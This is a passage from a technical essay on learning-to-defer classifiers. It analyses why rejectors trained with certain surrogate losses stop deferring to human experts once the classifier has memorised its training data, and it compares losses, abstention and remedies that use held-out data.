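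Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, is another possible cause. Mozannar and Sontag set it to 0.0005, which amounts to adding 0.00025 times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. Perfect deferral at k = 5 lowers the loss by 0.0005, so an increase of only 2 in that sum would cancel the benefit. A rejector that sorts images probably needs larger weights than one that gives them all the same low score, so never deferring might have the lower total loss once the penalty is included. The comparison is rough because WideResNets rescale signals between layers, which makes the size of many weights unimportant.

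Nobody appears to have tested any of these explanations on the mixture loss. Mozannar and Sontag compared a single network for the classifier and rejector with two separate ones and found identical results, but they tested only their own loss. They report one weight-decay setting for CIFAR-10. Tracking s separately for the expert's known and unknown classes, with and without weight decay, would help distinguish the explanations.

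### Ties when training counts errors

The expert's remaining advantage of 0.001 comes from cross-entropy, which distinguishes a probability of 0.999 from certainty, while an error count does not. If the classifier makes no errors on the training set, never deferring also produces no errors and is therefore one of the best rules on that data.

Deferring a training image adds no error when the expert is right about it. At k = 5, the expert is right on all 25,000 images from the known classes and, by luck, on about 2,500 of the others. A rule that defers any subset of these roughly 27,500 images also makes no training errors, so rules with no training errors can have coverage anywhere from about 45% to 100%.

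Even the treatment of ties can decide whether a rule defers. Mozannar and Sontag's version of the best possible rule sends ties to the expert. Suppose a rejector applied this rule to the training results and treated the classifier and the expert as each certain to be right on every image it had classified correctly. The rejector would defer all 27,500 images, or none if ties went to the classifier instead.

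The fourth premise matters on new images, where these rules perform differently. Never deferring gives the finished classifier's accuracy of about 90%. Deferring on exactly the five classes the expert knows would give about 95% if the classifier were equally accurate on all ten. Mozannar and Sontag point out that the classifier's test accuracy was still improving while its training loss went to zero. Fitting the training set removed nearly all the evidence of where the expert would have helped, without making the classifier worse.

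For tasks with two labels, Mozannar and Sontag proved a limit on how much worse the classifier and rejector with the fewest training errors can do on new cases than the best available pair. The limit includes terms for how well the classifier and the rejector could fit random labels. Networks like those of Zhang and colleagues can fit random labels perfectly, which makes these terms so large that the limit guarantees nothing.

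A tie between deferring and predicting doesn't have to end in collapse. Mozannar and colleagues deliberately built the same tie into a surrogate loss, so that when the human is right, the system incurs no penalty for either deferring or learning the label itself. On CIFAR-10, this method beat the next-best one by 0.8 points on average, though it included a setting, tuned on validation data, that could add an ordinary classification loss. The network had only three layers and may never have fitted its training set, so the result does not show how the method would behave once the classifier made no training errors.

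## Justified non-deferral and other failures that resemble the collapse

A deferral rate of zero is not proof of a collapse, because the best rule also never defers if the classifier is at least as good as the expert on every kind of case, or if the penalty for asking the expert outweighs the benefit.

### A test on held-out data

A rejector has collapsed if it has stopped deferring even though held-out data show an identifiable group of cases, G, on which the expert beats the classifier by more than the cost of asking:

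P(m = y | G) − P(h(x) = y | G) > c

The cost c is measured in errors, so at c = 0.05, 20 questions to the radiologist are as bad as one wrong diagnosis. In the support-device example, 40% of films show a device, and the radiologist's advantage on those films is 0.15. At c = 0.05, deferring them lowers the system's loss by 0.40 × (0.15 − 0.05), or 4 points, so a rejector that never defers has collapsed. At c = 0.20, the same rejector is correct, because deferring a film adds more to the loss than the radiologist's advantage removes.

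A group is identifiable if a rejector could recognise it from the input alone. The images the expert gets right are not such a group, because some are lucky guesses. Developers also have to choose the group before they see the held-out results, or confirm it on a second set of data. If they search enough groups, the expert will look better on some of them by chance.

Small groups often contain too few films to distinguish a collapse from justified non-deferral. Suppose that in a group of 200 held-out films, the radiologist alone is right on 24 and the classifier alone is right on 10. Her accuracy is 7 percentage points higher, with a 95% margin of error of about 5.6 points. That is reasonable evidence of a collapse if there is no penalty for asking her, but not if the penalty is 0.02.

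The test also requires the expert's answers on cases the system would have decided itself. A hospital whose system never defers collects no such answers in normal use, so it cannot detect the problem from its own records.

### A harmless case and a costly one

The CIFAR-10 experiment includes an example of each situation, with no penalty for asking the expert in either. At k = 7, the system trained with the mixture loss never deferred, and it was 6.09 points less accurate than the one trained with Mozannar and Sontag's new loss. When the latter deferred an image, the expert was right 96.67% of the time. Even a system with a simple rejector that only predicts whether an image belongs to the expert's classes reached 95.28% accuracy, almost five points above the system that never deferred. The mixture loss's rejector had therefore collapsed, since several other methods could find images worth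 deferring.

At k = 1, where the expert knows only one class, never deferring lowered accuracy by 0.01 points. Deferring can even reduce accuracy there: the system with the class-recognising rejector scored 89.54%, compared with 90.47% for a classifier working alone, a difference of 93 images. The expert was right on only 85.3% of the images it received, partly because some came from classes it doesn't know.

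The system that never deferred at k = 1 may still have missed a small gain. Mozannar and Sontag also tried a variant of their loss that gives the classifier less reason to learn images the expert gets right. The system trained with it reached 90.92% accuracy, getting 52 more images right than the one that never deferred. But the paper gives one figure per method, and an accuracy near 90% on 10,000 images has a standard error of about 0.3 points, so the difference is too small to show that the rejector had collapsed.

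A penalty for each deferral would change the conclusion in other rows too. At k = 5, the new loss gained 300 correct answers by deferring 2,865 images, or about one for every ten deferrals. If the penalty were more than 0.105 correct answers per deferral, this rule would be worse than never deferring, although a more selective rule might still be better.

### When the input determines the label

In the chest X-ray experiments, the labels are what expert radiologists conclude from the X-ray alone. Mozannar and Sontag point out that a sufficiently flexible classifier with enough training data could therefore predict every label without an expert. Deferral helps in such a task only because the data or the network's capacity is limited, and it helps less as the data and capacity grow.

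Their results on CIFAR-10 with smaller training sets are consistent with this. With the expert at k = 5, the system trained with the new loss kept 25.7% of the test images after training on 1,000 examples, 46.51% after 10,000 and 71.35% after 50,000. The classifier's accuracy on the images it kept rose from 62.84% to 82.11% to 95.42%. Coverage can therefore rise because the classifier has become better on new images, so a rise alone does not show that deferral has collapsed.

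A better classifier can also turn a collapse into justified non-deferral, even if the expert stays the same. Suppose each question to the expert is penalized as 0.05 errors, the classifier's errors are spread evenly over the classes, and nothing in an image shows that the classifier will get it wrong. If the classifier is 90.4% accurate, deferring an image from a class the expert knows prevents 0.096 errors on average, which is more than the penalty. If the classifier is 96.2% accurate, as well-tuned networks of this type are, deferring prevents only 0.038 errors, so the system should never defer.

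More data cannot make up for information that the input lacks. Mozannar and Sontag describe an artificial task with an expert who is always right on one group of cases. In part of that group, a complicated boundary separates the two labels, and a flexible classifier could learn it from enough examples. In another part, only the expert's additional information separates them. With enough data, a deferral rule can rightly stop deferring cases in the first part, but it should keep deferring those in the second however much data there is.

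To test the effect of missing information on real images, they hid the left side of every X-ray during training and testing. This did not affect the simulated expert, whose accuracy depended only on whether the X-ray showed support devices. Every method's best score fell considerably, but the new loss still scored higher than two methods based on confidence. They did not run the mixture loss, so the experiment cannot show whether a rejector trained with that loss would have stopped deferring when the expert had a lasting advantage.

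### Abstaining at a constant cost

In rejection learning, where a classifier can abstain for a fixed penalty c, the best rule is to abstain when the true probability of the most likely label is below 1 − c. If that probability is above 1 − c in every case, the classifier should never abstain.

Fitting the training set removes the reason to abstain more directly than the reason to defer. A perfect expert keeps a tiny advantage over the classifier, but abstaining carries a constant penalty. Once the classifier's training loss is below that penalty on every case, never abstaining gives the lowest training loss.

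Thulasidasan, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019), in *Combating Label Noise in Deep Learning Using Abstention*, studied a network of this kind, which they call a deep abstaining classifier. They wanted it to abstain on training images with unreliable labels instead of learning them. The network has one extra output, a, for the probability of abstaining. If ℓ is the cross-entropy of the class probabilities after rescaling them to add up to 1, the loss on an image is

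(1 − a) · ℓ + α · log(1/(1 − a))

The first term is the classification loss, reduced by the probability of abstaining, and the second is a penalty for abstaining, whose size depends on α. The gradient of this loss in the abstention score is

a · (α − (1 − a) · ℓ)

Training therefore raises the score while (1 − a) · ℓ is greater than α. For a fixed ℓ above α, the score settles at a = 1 − α/ℓ. With α = 0.5, a network that is guessing among ten classes has ℓ = 2.30 and settles at a = 0.78. When ℓ falls to 1, a falls to 0.5, and once ℓ is 0.5 or less, training pushes a towards zero.

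The network also keeps learning the labels of images on which it abstains. Thulasidasan and colleagues proved that gradient descent on this loss never lowers the score of the labelled class, although the factor 1 − a slows learning. Eventually the classification loss on those images becomes so low that abstaining no longer reduces the total loss. If α is close to zero, however, a can reach 1 first, and then learning stops. They conclude that the abstention rate tends to either 0 or 1 with a fixed α and unlimited training. Their proof is only a sketch, and it seems to assume that the network can fit every label, including wrong ones.

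They tested this on STL-10, a dataset of photographs in ten classes with 5,000 training images. They added a smudge to 10% of the training images and gave those images random labels, so a useful network would learn to abstain on smudged images. Training lasted 200 epochs, with no abstention during the first 20.

With a fixed penalty, the network tended to abstain on everything or on nothing. When it learned to abstain on the smudged images, the behaviour did not last. The abstention rate fell steeply at epochs 60 and 120, when the training schedule halved the learning rate. Thulasidasan and colleagues think the smaller steps allowed the network to memorise the random labels. A lower learning rate also helps a network fit correctly labelled images, which would justify a reduction in abstention. But accuracy on validation data got worse after the drops, which supports the memorisation explanation.

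They then adjusted the penalty, α, during training, starting it after epoch 20 at 1/64 of the estimated threshold for abstaining and raising it steadily. The network at first abstained on all but the easiest images, then on fewer and fewer, until it settled at about 10% of the training set between epochs 120 and 150. At the epoch with the best validation results, it abstained on most of the smudged test images and few others. After the learning rate was cut again at epoch 160, the network began to memorise the training data. Tuning the penalty had kept it from abstaining on every image, but the abstention rate still eventually fell to 0.

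This is useful evidence about the collapse because it comes from another group, with a different network and dataset. It shows a network ceasing to abstain, an option with a fixed loss, as it fits its training labels. The abstention rate over time is also better documented than the deferral rate in the CIFAR-10 experiment. However, the labels that the network memorised were deliberately random, and there was no expert whose mistakes a rejector had to predict.

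### Deferral costs that weaken the classifier

A high penalty for asking an expert can justify almost never deferring. In *Mitigating Underfitting in Learning to Defer with Consistent Losses*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained systems on CIFAR-10 with an expert who was right 94% of the time on five classes and guessed on the rest. With a penalty of 0.4 per deferral, deferring an image from those five classes lowers the expected loss only if the classifier has less than a 54% chance of being right. One system kept 99.98% of the test images and had a total error of 24.43%, so its classifier was right about 76% of the time. Not deferring was therefore correct, unless a rejector could pick out images that the classifier gets wrong more than 46% of the time.

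The same cost can keep the classifier from learning the labels properly during training. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, traced this problem to how Mozannar and Sontag's loss handles costs. That loss treats deferring as one more class and gives each class a weight equal to the highest possible cost minus the cost of choosing that class. Without an added cost for deferring, the highest cost is 1, so the true label has a weight of 1 and the wrong labels have a weight of 0.

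A charge of c raises the highest cost to 1 + c, because the system can incur the charge and still get a wrong answer. A wrong label still costs 1, which is c below the maximum, so it gets a weight of c. Training then rewards the network for giving some probability to every wrong label. This is label smoothing, and a little of it can be useful, but here the amount grows with the charge and the number of labels.

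Suppose an image's label is certain and the expert gets it wrong. With K labels, the loss is lowest when the true label has probability (1 + c)/(1 + Kc) and each wrong label has probability c/(1 + Kc). For K = 100, these are 10% and 0.9% at c = 0.1, and 3.4% and 1.0% at c = 0.4. The true label still has the highest probability, so the loss remains consistent, but a network trained on limited data can easily rank another label above it.

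Narasimhan and colleagues showed this effect on CIFAR-100 with a small network as the classifier and a larger one as the expert. As they raised c from 0 towards 1, the classifier's accuracy on its training images fell substantially, and its probabilities became more evenly spread. They used a simplified version of the loss. The original 2020 version smooths the labels only of images the expert gets wrong.

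Unfortunately, those are the images for which the system most needs its classifier. Liu and colleagues calculated that, for an expert with accuracy q on a given image, the loss divides the gap between the best label and its rivals by

1 + (1 − c)q + Kc(1 − q)

With 100 labels and a cost of 0.1, the gap shrinks by a factor of 2.4 if the expert is 94% accurate and about 11 if the expert is guessing.

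In their CIFAR-100 experiment, the expert was 94% accurate on 50 classes and guessed on the others. As the penalty for each deferral rose from 0.1 to 0.4, the total error under the ordinary loss rose from 22.18% to 35.32%, while coverage rose from 80.18% to 87.12%. A rising error and a falling deferral rate might look like the beginning of a collapse. Some of the increase came from the deferral penalties, which the total includes, but without them the share of wrong answers still rose from about 20% to 30%.

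Liu and colleagues also tested a corrected loss, which replaces the smoothing over all labels with a term for the label that the network currently ranks highest. At a deferral cost of 0.4, its coverage was 88.06%, slightly higher than the ordinary loss's, but its total error was only 24.41%, or about 20% without the deferral cost. The two systems deferred at nearly the same rate, so the ordinary loss's much higher error probably came from a worse classifier rather than from deferring too rarely.

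### Too many experts

A classifier can also underfit when deferring carries no penalty, if the system has several experts. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When More Experts Hurt*, studied the usual extension of these losses, which adds a deferral output for each expert. Every expert who is right about a training image adds to the weight on deferring. The loss is therefore lowest when the probability given to each label is its true probability divided by 1 plus the sum of the experts' accuracies. A single expert can at most halve a label's probability, but adding more experts lowers it further.

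The main test used ImageNet, a photo collection with 1,000 classes, about 120 of them dog breeds. Each simulated expert specialised in five breeds and was 88% accurate on those (one caption gives 85%), 75% accurate on other dogs and at chance level on everything else. The ideal network gives the correct breed a probability of about 25% with 4 experts and about 6% with 20.

Adding experts should never make the best possible system worse, because the system can ignore them. But as the number of experts rose from 4 to 20, error rose from 42.74% to 48.00% for the system trained with the extended cross-entropy loss, and from 45.77% to 66.56% for the one trained with a loss that treats each output as a separate yes-or-no question. Coverage under the cross-entropy loss fell only slightly, from 89.08% to 88.51%.

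Most of the additional errors under the cross-entropy loss must have been on images the classifier kept, because the system deferred only about 11% of the images and, if those were mostly dogs, the experts were right on at least three-quarters of them. This doesn't quite fit the theory, which predicts flattened probabilities on dogs but hardly any flattening on other images, where the experts only guess. Possibly this is because one small network handles all the images. Based on the weights in the loss, dogs account for about a third of the training signal with 4 experts and two-thirds with 20, which may leave too little capacity for the other classes.

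Liu and colleagues reduced the problem by counting only one correct expert for each training image, the one the network ranks highest. The error then stayed between 41% and 42.2% for any number of experts, which is good evidence that the added weight on deferring caused the problem.

They found a similar pattern with human experts on MiceBone, a set of microscope images of collagen fibres. As the number of annotators rose from two to eight, the error under the cross-entropy loss rose from 15.17% to 16.72%. Coverage fell from 60.92% to 43.62%, so the system relied more on its experts as the classifier weakened. In a collapse, coverage rises because the classifier looks better than it is.

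### Comparing the symptoms

To tell these failures apart, developers need the classifier's own cross-entropy, calculated from its label probabilities after rescaling them to add up to 1. When the expert is right about an image, Mozannar and Sontag's loss rewards both predicting the true label and deferring, so even a perfect network cannot get below 1.39 on that image. A developer who looked only at the training loss could mistake this minimum for underfitting.

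The first two rows of the table can have the same training loss and deferral rate. Only comparing the classifier with the expert on held-out cases can distinguish them.

| Classifier's training loss | Classifier's held-out loss | Deferral rate over time | Likely diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near zero | Clearly higher, and the expert is worth the cost on some group | Falls to zero | Collapse |
| Low, possibly near zero | No group on which the expert is worth the cost | Falls to zero or starts there | Justified non-deferral |
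| Near zero, even on random labels | Worsens as abstention ends | Abstention falls, often after a cut in the learning rate | Memorisation by an abstaining classifier |
| High, and higher when asking costs more | Also high | Need not reach zero, but lower at higher costs | Underfitting from the deferral cost |
| High, and higher with more experts | Also high | Need not fall, and may be higher with more experts | Underfitting from several experts |

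## Whether the loss function is to blame

Mozannar and Sontag blamed the mixture loss itself. In the main text of their paper, they list "Consistency" as one of three reasons why their own loss did better. They discuss the failure under that heading and write that the result "hints that classification consistency is crucial". If so, developers can fix the problem by changing the loss and keep training the classifier and the rejector on the same data. But the mechanism they describe there is the classifier's training loss going to zero, while consistency describes how a loss behaves with unlimited data, when memorisation plays no part.

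### Two kinds of consistency

Minimising a consistent loss leads to the best possible rule if data are unlimited and the rule can be any function. In practice, the rule must come from a limited set, such as straight boundaries or networks of one design. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) therefore also define realizable consistency, which applies when some classifier and rejector in that set make no errors together. Minimising a realizable-consistent loss then yields a pair that also makes no errors. A loss can be consistent without being realizable-consistent, and vice versa.

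Mozannar and Sontag proved that the mixture loss is realizable-consistent but not consistent. To show realizable consistency, they take an error-free classifier-rejector pair and multiply all its scores by increasingly large numbers. The rejector's probabilities move towards 0 and 1, the classifier's probability for the true label moves towards 1 on the cases it keeps, and the mixture loss falls towards zero. Each system error adds at least 0.35 to the loss, so a pair whose average loss is close to zero must make very few errors.

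This guarantee does not prevent the collapse, because once the classifier has fitted its training set, never deferring produces no errors on that set. Minimising the mixture loss on those data can therefore lead to a system that never defers, which is consistent with the proof.

### Entropy against error

The mixture loss is inconsistent because it measures the two parties on different scales. With unlimited data, the classifier learns the true label probabilities, which are η₁, η₂ and so on for a given case. Its average cross-entropy on such cases is then their entropy:

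H = −(η₁ ln η₁ + η₂ ln η₂ + …)

If a wrong answer from the expert has a loss of 1, the expert's average loss is the expert's error rate. The rejector therefore defers when the entropy is at least as large as that error rate. The best possible rule would compare the expert's error rate with the classifier's, which is 1 minus the largest label probability.

Suppose the label probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 and the expert is wrong 20% of the time. The classifier is wrong only 10% of the time, so it should keep the case. But the entropy is 0.325, which is more than the expert's error rate of 0.2, so the mixture loss favours deferring, and the error rate doubles.

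With this expert loss, the mistake can only cause too much deferral, which is the opposite of the collapse. Since −ln η is never less than 1 − η, the entropy is at least the sum of η(1 − η) over the labels, which is never less than 1 minus the largest probability. Entropy is therefore never less than the classifier's error, so the mixture loss defers every case that the best rule defers, and some that it should keep.

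The CIFAR-10 experiment used a penalty of 2.303 for each expert mistake instead of 1, so its rejector compares the entropy with 2.303 times the expert's error rate. In the example, the entropy is 0.325 and the scaled error rate is 0.46, so the classifier correctly keeps the case.

The higher penalty for expert errors can also cause too little deferral. Suppose the label probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4 and the expert is wrong 35% of the time. The best rule defers, because the classifier is wrong 40% of the time. But the classifier's lowest possible average loss is the entropy, 0.67, while the expert's average loss is 0.81, so the rule that minimizes the mixture loss doesn't defer. When only two labels are plausible, the loss is biased against deferring if the more likely label has a probability below about 0.76, and is still biased towards deferring above that.

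The inconsistency can also reduce deferral, but its effect is far too small to explain the collapse. At k = 5, the expert is always right about cats and guesses about dogs. If a photograph is equally likely to show either, the expert is right 55% of the time and the classifier 50%, yet minimizing the mixture loss keeps the image with the classifier, because the classifier's loss (its entropy, 0.69) is lower than the expert's (1.04). Few of the photographs are that ambiguous, since human annotators label about 95% of them correctly. When an image clearly shows a cat, the expert's loss is practically zero and even the inconsistent rule defers. With unlimited data, minimizing the mixture loss would have sent most images of the five classes the expert knows to the expert, but the trained system sent almost none.

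Mozannar and Sontag also mention a broader mismatch between the losses that training compares and the errors that the two parties make. This mismatch describes the experiment better, because the classifier's training loss was near zero while it got almost 10% of new images wrong. But the gap comes from measuring the loss on images the classifier has memorised, and it can also occur with a consistent loss.

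### Deferral as an extra label

The loss that Mozannar and Sontag proposed instead gives the network one output for each label and one more for deferring. A softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Write p_y for the probability of the true label and p_d for the probability of deferring. The softmax loss on one case is

−ln p_y − 1{m = y} · ln p_d

The system defers when p_d is at least as large as the highest label probability.

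When the expert is wrong about a training image, only the first term, −ln p_y, remains, and the loss is lowest when all the probability is on the true label. When the expert is right, the loss is −ln(p_y · p_d). The two probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so their product is largest, and the loss lowest, when each is one half, which leaves answering and deferring tied.

Under the softmax loss, fitting the labels does not remove the reason to defer. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates* gives a formula for the loss's gradient that covers several experts. With one expert, the gradient in the deferral score is 2p_d − 1 if the expert is right and p_d if the expert is wrong. Suppose the network gives the true label a probability of 0.999 and deferring 0.0005. If the expert is right, the gradient is −0.999, a strong push towards deferring. The push remains because the softmax loss uses the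 expert's answer as a separate training target, without comparing the expert's loss with the classifier's. Under the mixture loss, the corresponding push shrinks along with the classifier's loss.

With unlimited data, the softmax loss is lowest when the model gives each label its true probability divided by 1 + q, where q is the expert's chance of being right, and sets the deferral probability p_d to q/(1 + q). The divisor is the same for every output, so the largest output identifies the best choice, which makes the loss consistent.

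Mozannar and Sontag also tried a weight, α, that multiplies the label's term when the expert is right. The loss on such an image is −α ln p_y − ln p_d, which is lowest when the label has probability α/(1 + α) and deferring has probability 1/(1 + α). At α = 0.5 these are 1/3 and 2/3, which breaks the tie in favour of the expert.

Any α other than 1 makes the loss inconsistent. If the expert is equally accurate on every label, then a system trained at α = 0.5 with unlimited data should learn to defer every case on which the expert is right more than two-thirds of the time, even if the classifier is never wrong. This does no harm with the CIFAR-10 expert, who is perfect on some classes, but it could do a lot of harm with a radiologist who is right 70% of the time.

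### What the fitted networks did

The best evidence for changing the loss is that doing so worked in the same experiment. At k = 5, the network trained with the softmax loss still sent 28.65% of the test images to the expert after fitting its training set perfectly.

The network also chose fairly well which images to defer. The expert was right on 88.81% of the 2,865 deferred images. Since it misses nine in ten images from the classes it doesn't know, about 2,500 of the deferred images must have come from the five classes it does know. The network therefore deferred about half of the images from those five classes and only about 7% of the rest.

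The tie at one half may explain why it deferred half of them. On a training image from a known class, the label's output and the deferral output should end up almost equal. If the network is slightly unsure of the label on a new image, it splits the label's half between classes, perhaps into 0.45 for a cat and 0.05 for a deer, while the deferral output stays near 0.5, so the system defers. If the network is sure of the label, who answers depends on small errors in the outputs. Mozannar and Sontag did not publish the outputs, so this is a guess, but it fits the classifier's 95.42% accuracy on the images it kept.

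Deferral showed no sign of fading under the softmax loss as training went on. Early stopping made no difference, and training for more than 200 epochs did not lower test accuracy. If the system had stopped deferring at k = 5, test accuracy would have fallen by about three points, a drop large enough to notice.

However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of consistency, because the softmax and mixture losses also differ in other ways. One difference is whether the reason to defer weakens as the classifier fits its labels, and the other methods in the experiment help to separate the effect of this difference from that of consistency.

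| Method | Consistent | Reason to defer fades as the classifier fits | At the end of training on CIFAR-10, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture loss | No | Yes | Almost never deferred |
| Softmax loss, α = 1 | Yes | No | Deferred 28.65% |
| Softmax loss, α = 0.5 | No | No | Deferred; expert right on 93.71% of deferred images |
| Confidence | Yes | No | Deferred 27.88% |
| Rejector that only recognises the expert's classes | No | No | Deferred; expert right on 89.33% of deferred images |

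Two inconsistent methods kept deferring, so inconsistency alone does not cause the collapse. The inconsistent version of the softmax loss was more accurate than the consistent one at every setting from k = 1 to k = 9, by 0.6 points on average. The results in the table fit the other explanation better, because only the method that compared the expert with the classifier's shrinking training loss stopped deferring. The table covers only five methods, with a single figure for each, so it cannot prove that explanation.

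Consistency was no advantage in the experiment with straight boundaries either. The consistent loss, softmax with α = 1, only matched the Confidence method, while the mixture loss beat that method by more than four points. The best results came from α = 0, which drops the label term from the loss whenever the expert is right. A single straight boundary could not fit both groups, so the classifier did better by leaving one of them to the expert than by trying to fit both, as the consistent loss trained it to do.

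### Consistent losses that could still collapse

A consistent loss can compare the same shrinking quantities as the mixture loss. Mozannar and Sontag suggest one without testing it. They describe the rejector's task as choosing the cheaper of two options, and propose training it with a more general form of their loss, which accepts any costs. With the classifier's loss ℓ_c and the expert's loss ℓ_e as the costs, the rejector's loss on a case is

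−(M − ℓ_c) · ln(1 − s) − (M − ℓ_e) · ln s

where s is the probability of deferring and M is the larger of the two costs. This loss is consistent for choosing the option with the lower average cost.

Suppose the classifier has a training loss of 0.001 on every case. When the expert is right, the weight on deferring is 0.001. When the expert is wrong, the weight on keeping the case is about 2.3. For a group on which the expert is right 94% of the time, the loss is lowest at

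s = (0.94 × 0.001) / (0.94 × 0.001 + 0.06 × 2.302) ≈ 0.007

The rejector would defer none of the group, even if the classifier were right on only 80% of new cases from it. It would have correctly learned the rule that the costs imply, but those costs would be wrong for new cases. The softmax loss avoids this only because its costs are errors and its deferral output is trained directly on the expert's record.

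The mixture form can also be made consistent. In *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification*, Liu, Regol and colleagues (2026) weight each model's loss by the probability that a router chooses the model, as in the mixture loss, but replace cross-entropy with a hinge loss. A hinge loss is exactly zero once the scores of all the wrong labels are low enough. With K labels and unlimited data, the lowest average hinge loss is K/(K − 1) times the model's error rate, so comparing hinge losses amounts to comparing error rates. They proved that the router and the models approach the best possible system as the hinge loss approaches its minimum.

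Their systems choose among several trained models and have no fixed expert. In a version with a fixed expert, each expert mistake would need a loss of K/(K − 1), or 1.11 with ten labels, to keep the comparison fair. Once the classifier had fitted its training set, its hinge loss could be exactly zero on every image, so even a perfect expert would have no advantage, whereas cross-entropy leaves it an advantage of 0.001. Never deferring would then be one of the rules with the lowest training loss, and every expert mistake would push the rejector towards it.

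Losses that are both realizable-consistent and Bayes-consistent are no safer. Mozannar and colleagues showed that the softmax loss is not realizable-consistent and proposed a loss that is, but left open whether it was also Bayes-consistent. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) answered that question in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* by proving both properties for a specific loss. In 2025, Mao and colleagues extended the family to several experts. When there is one expert, and that expert is right about a training image, these losses depend only on the sum p_y + p_d, so once a network has learned the label, raising p_d does little to reduce the loss.

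If the outputs are again 0.999 for the label and 0.0005 for deferring, an expert's correct answer pushes the deferral score up by only 0.00000025 under the logarithmic member of the family, compared with 0.999 under the softmax loss. A mistake by the expert pushes the score down by 0.0005, 2,000 times as far as a correct answer pushes it up. The mixture loss has nearly the same imbalance when the classifier's loss is this low.

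In the available experiment with this family, however, the system deferred too much. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates* tested a version for several experts on CIFAR-10. The classifier was right on only about 10% of images, no better than guessing, while the system was right on 70.3%, so the experts must have been answering for nearly every image. On a dataset of forest types, the same loss led to 100% deferral. A loss that depends on the sum is low whether the label or the deferral output takes all the probability, so the result may depend on which one gets more probability early in training.

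### Separate outputs and overconfident classifiers

*Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (Verma and Nalisnick, 2022) replaces the shared softmax with a separate yes-or-no estimate for each output. One output estimates whether the image is a cat, another whether it is a dog, and the deferral output estimates whether the expert is right. This one-vs-all loss is also consistent. If the expert is right about a training image, the loss pushes both the true label's output and the deferral output towards 1. A high output for the true label therefore doesn't lower the deferral output, and the model compares the two only when deciding whether to defer.

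Their main concern was whether the estimates are believable. Under the softmax loss, the estimate of the expert's accuracy is p_d/(1 − p_d), where p_d is the deferral output, so the estimate exceeds 1 when p_d is above one half. This happened on 39.4% of test images in a CIFAR-10 experiment with an expert who was right 75% of the time on five classes and 20% of the time on the others. The system must have deferred on all of those images, because no label's output can be higher than a deferral output above one half. If the classifier was anywhere near as good as the one in the 2020 experiment, that was too much deferral to an expert who was at most 75% accurate on any class.

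These results provide little evidence about the collapse. Verma and Nalisnick stopped training once the validation loss had not improved for 20 epochs, so the networks may never have fitted their training sets.

*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates* separates the outputs further, with an ordinary softmax for the labels and an independent yes-or-no output for each expert. The gradient for an expert's output depends only on that output and on whether the expert was right. On CIFAR-10 with 8 to 32 simulated experts, the systems were about one percentage point more accurate than a classifier working alone, so they must have deferred some images. The paper also notes that a consistency guarantee describes what a model trained with the loss would learn from unlimited data, not how the loss distributes its corrections during training. One consequence, which Liu and colleagues found, is that consistent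 losses can cause underfitting.

None of these designs corrects an overconfident classifier. Suppose a network trained with the softmax loss has memorised its training labels and assigns 99% probability to its answer on each of a group of new cases, although only 85% of those answers are right. It correctly estimates that the expert is right on 94% of them. The output for the predicted label is then 0.99/1.94, or 0.510, and the deferral output is 0.94/1.94, or 0.485. The system therefore defers none of these cases, and its accuracy on them is nine points lower than the expert's. The same happens in a design with separate outputs, where 0.99 is compared with 0.94 directly.

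*In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (Cao, Mozannar and colleagues) attributes the impossible estimates of the expert's accuracy to overconfident networks and to losses that treat deferral as interchangeable with a label. The loss it proposes keeps the estimate between 0 and 1, which makes it a valid probability but doesn't ensure that the classifier's confidence on new cases is correct.

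Mozannar and Sontag's results on CIFAR-100 may show the effect of overconfidence. At k = 100, the expert was right 94% of the time on every class, while an ordinary classifier reached 79.28%. The system trained with the softmax loss kept 49.07% of the test images and got 94.59% of them right. If it had kept only images on which the classifier had more than a 94% chance of being right, its accuracy on them should have been well above 94%, because many would have been easy. It probably kept quite a few that the expert would have handled better. Overall, the system was also right on 94.59% of images, barely better than the expert alone. It deferred too little, but it still sent about half the images to the expert, and the paper does not report how closely this network fitted its training data.

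No published study seems to have compared consistent and inconsistent losses on fully fitted networks while tracking coverage. The 2020 paper comes closest, but it reports only the softmax loss's final coverage on CIFAR-10 for every k, not how coverage changed during training. A more direct test would be to train a rejector twice with the consistent two-cost loss, first using the classifier's losses on its training images as costs, then using its losses on held-out images. If deferral stopped only in the first run, the cause would be the reuse of training data, since both runs would use the same loss function.

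## Training the classifier and the rejector on separate data

If reusing the training data causes the collapse, developers can prevent it by using the classifier's performance on cases it has not memorised to train the rejector. Mozannar and Sontag mention this idea in one sentence, and no later study appears to have repeated their experiment with separate data. The evidence therefore comes from related problems and from methods that researchers developed for other reasons.

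### The procedure

On CIFAR-10, the remedy would have four steps:

1. Set aside 5,000 of the 50,000 training images and train the classifier on the other 45,000.
2. Freeze the classifier.
3. Run it on the 5,000 held-out images, collect the expert's answers to the same images, and record both parties' losses.
4. Train the rejector on the 5,000 images, using the recorded losses.

The finished system needs a third set of images for testing, because the rejector has now trained on the second.

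Suppose the classifier gets 92% of new images right. The 5,000 held-out images used to train the rejector then include about 400 classifier errors. A fully fitted training set contains none, however large it is. If the expert has k = 5 and the errors are spread evenly over the classes, about 200 of the 400 are on images the expert always gets right.

The cross-entropy is also higher on held-out images. If the classifier gives the true label a probability of 0.999 when it is right and 0.01 when it is wrong, its average loss is 0.37 on held-out images, compared with 0.001 on the training set. An expert mistake then counts against deferral about 5 times as much as a correct answer counts in favour of it, instead of 2,300 times. If the expert is right 94% of the time on some group of images and each mistake has a loss of 2.303, the expert's average loss on that group is 0.14. This is above the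 classifier's training loss but below its held-out loss, so deferring those images, which is correct, gives the lower loss only when the held-out losses are used.

Held-out cross-entropy can also make the rejector defer when it shouldn't. An expert who is right only 88% of the time has an average loss of 0.28, still below the classifier's 0.37, so the rejector would defer to someone less accurate than the classifier. This happens because the classifier's confident mistakes inflate its average loss. A frozen classifier needs no gradient, so step 3 can record whether the classifier and the expert were each wrong instead of using cross-entropy. The rejector then compares error rates of 8% for the classifier and 12% for the expert, and leaves the images to the classifier.

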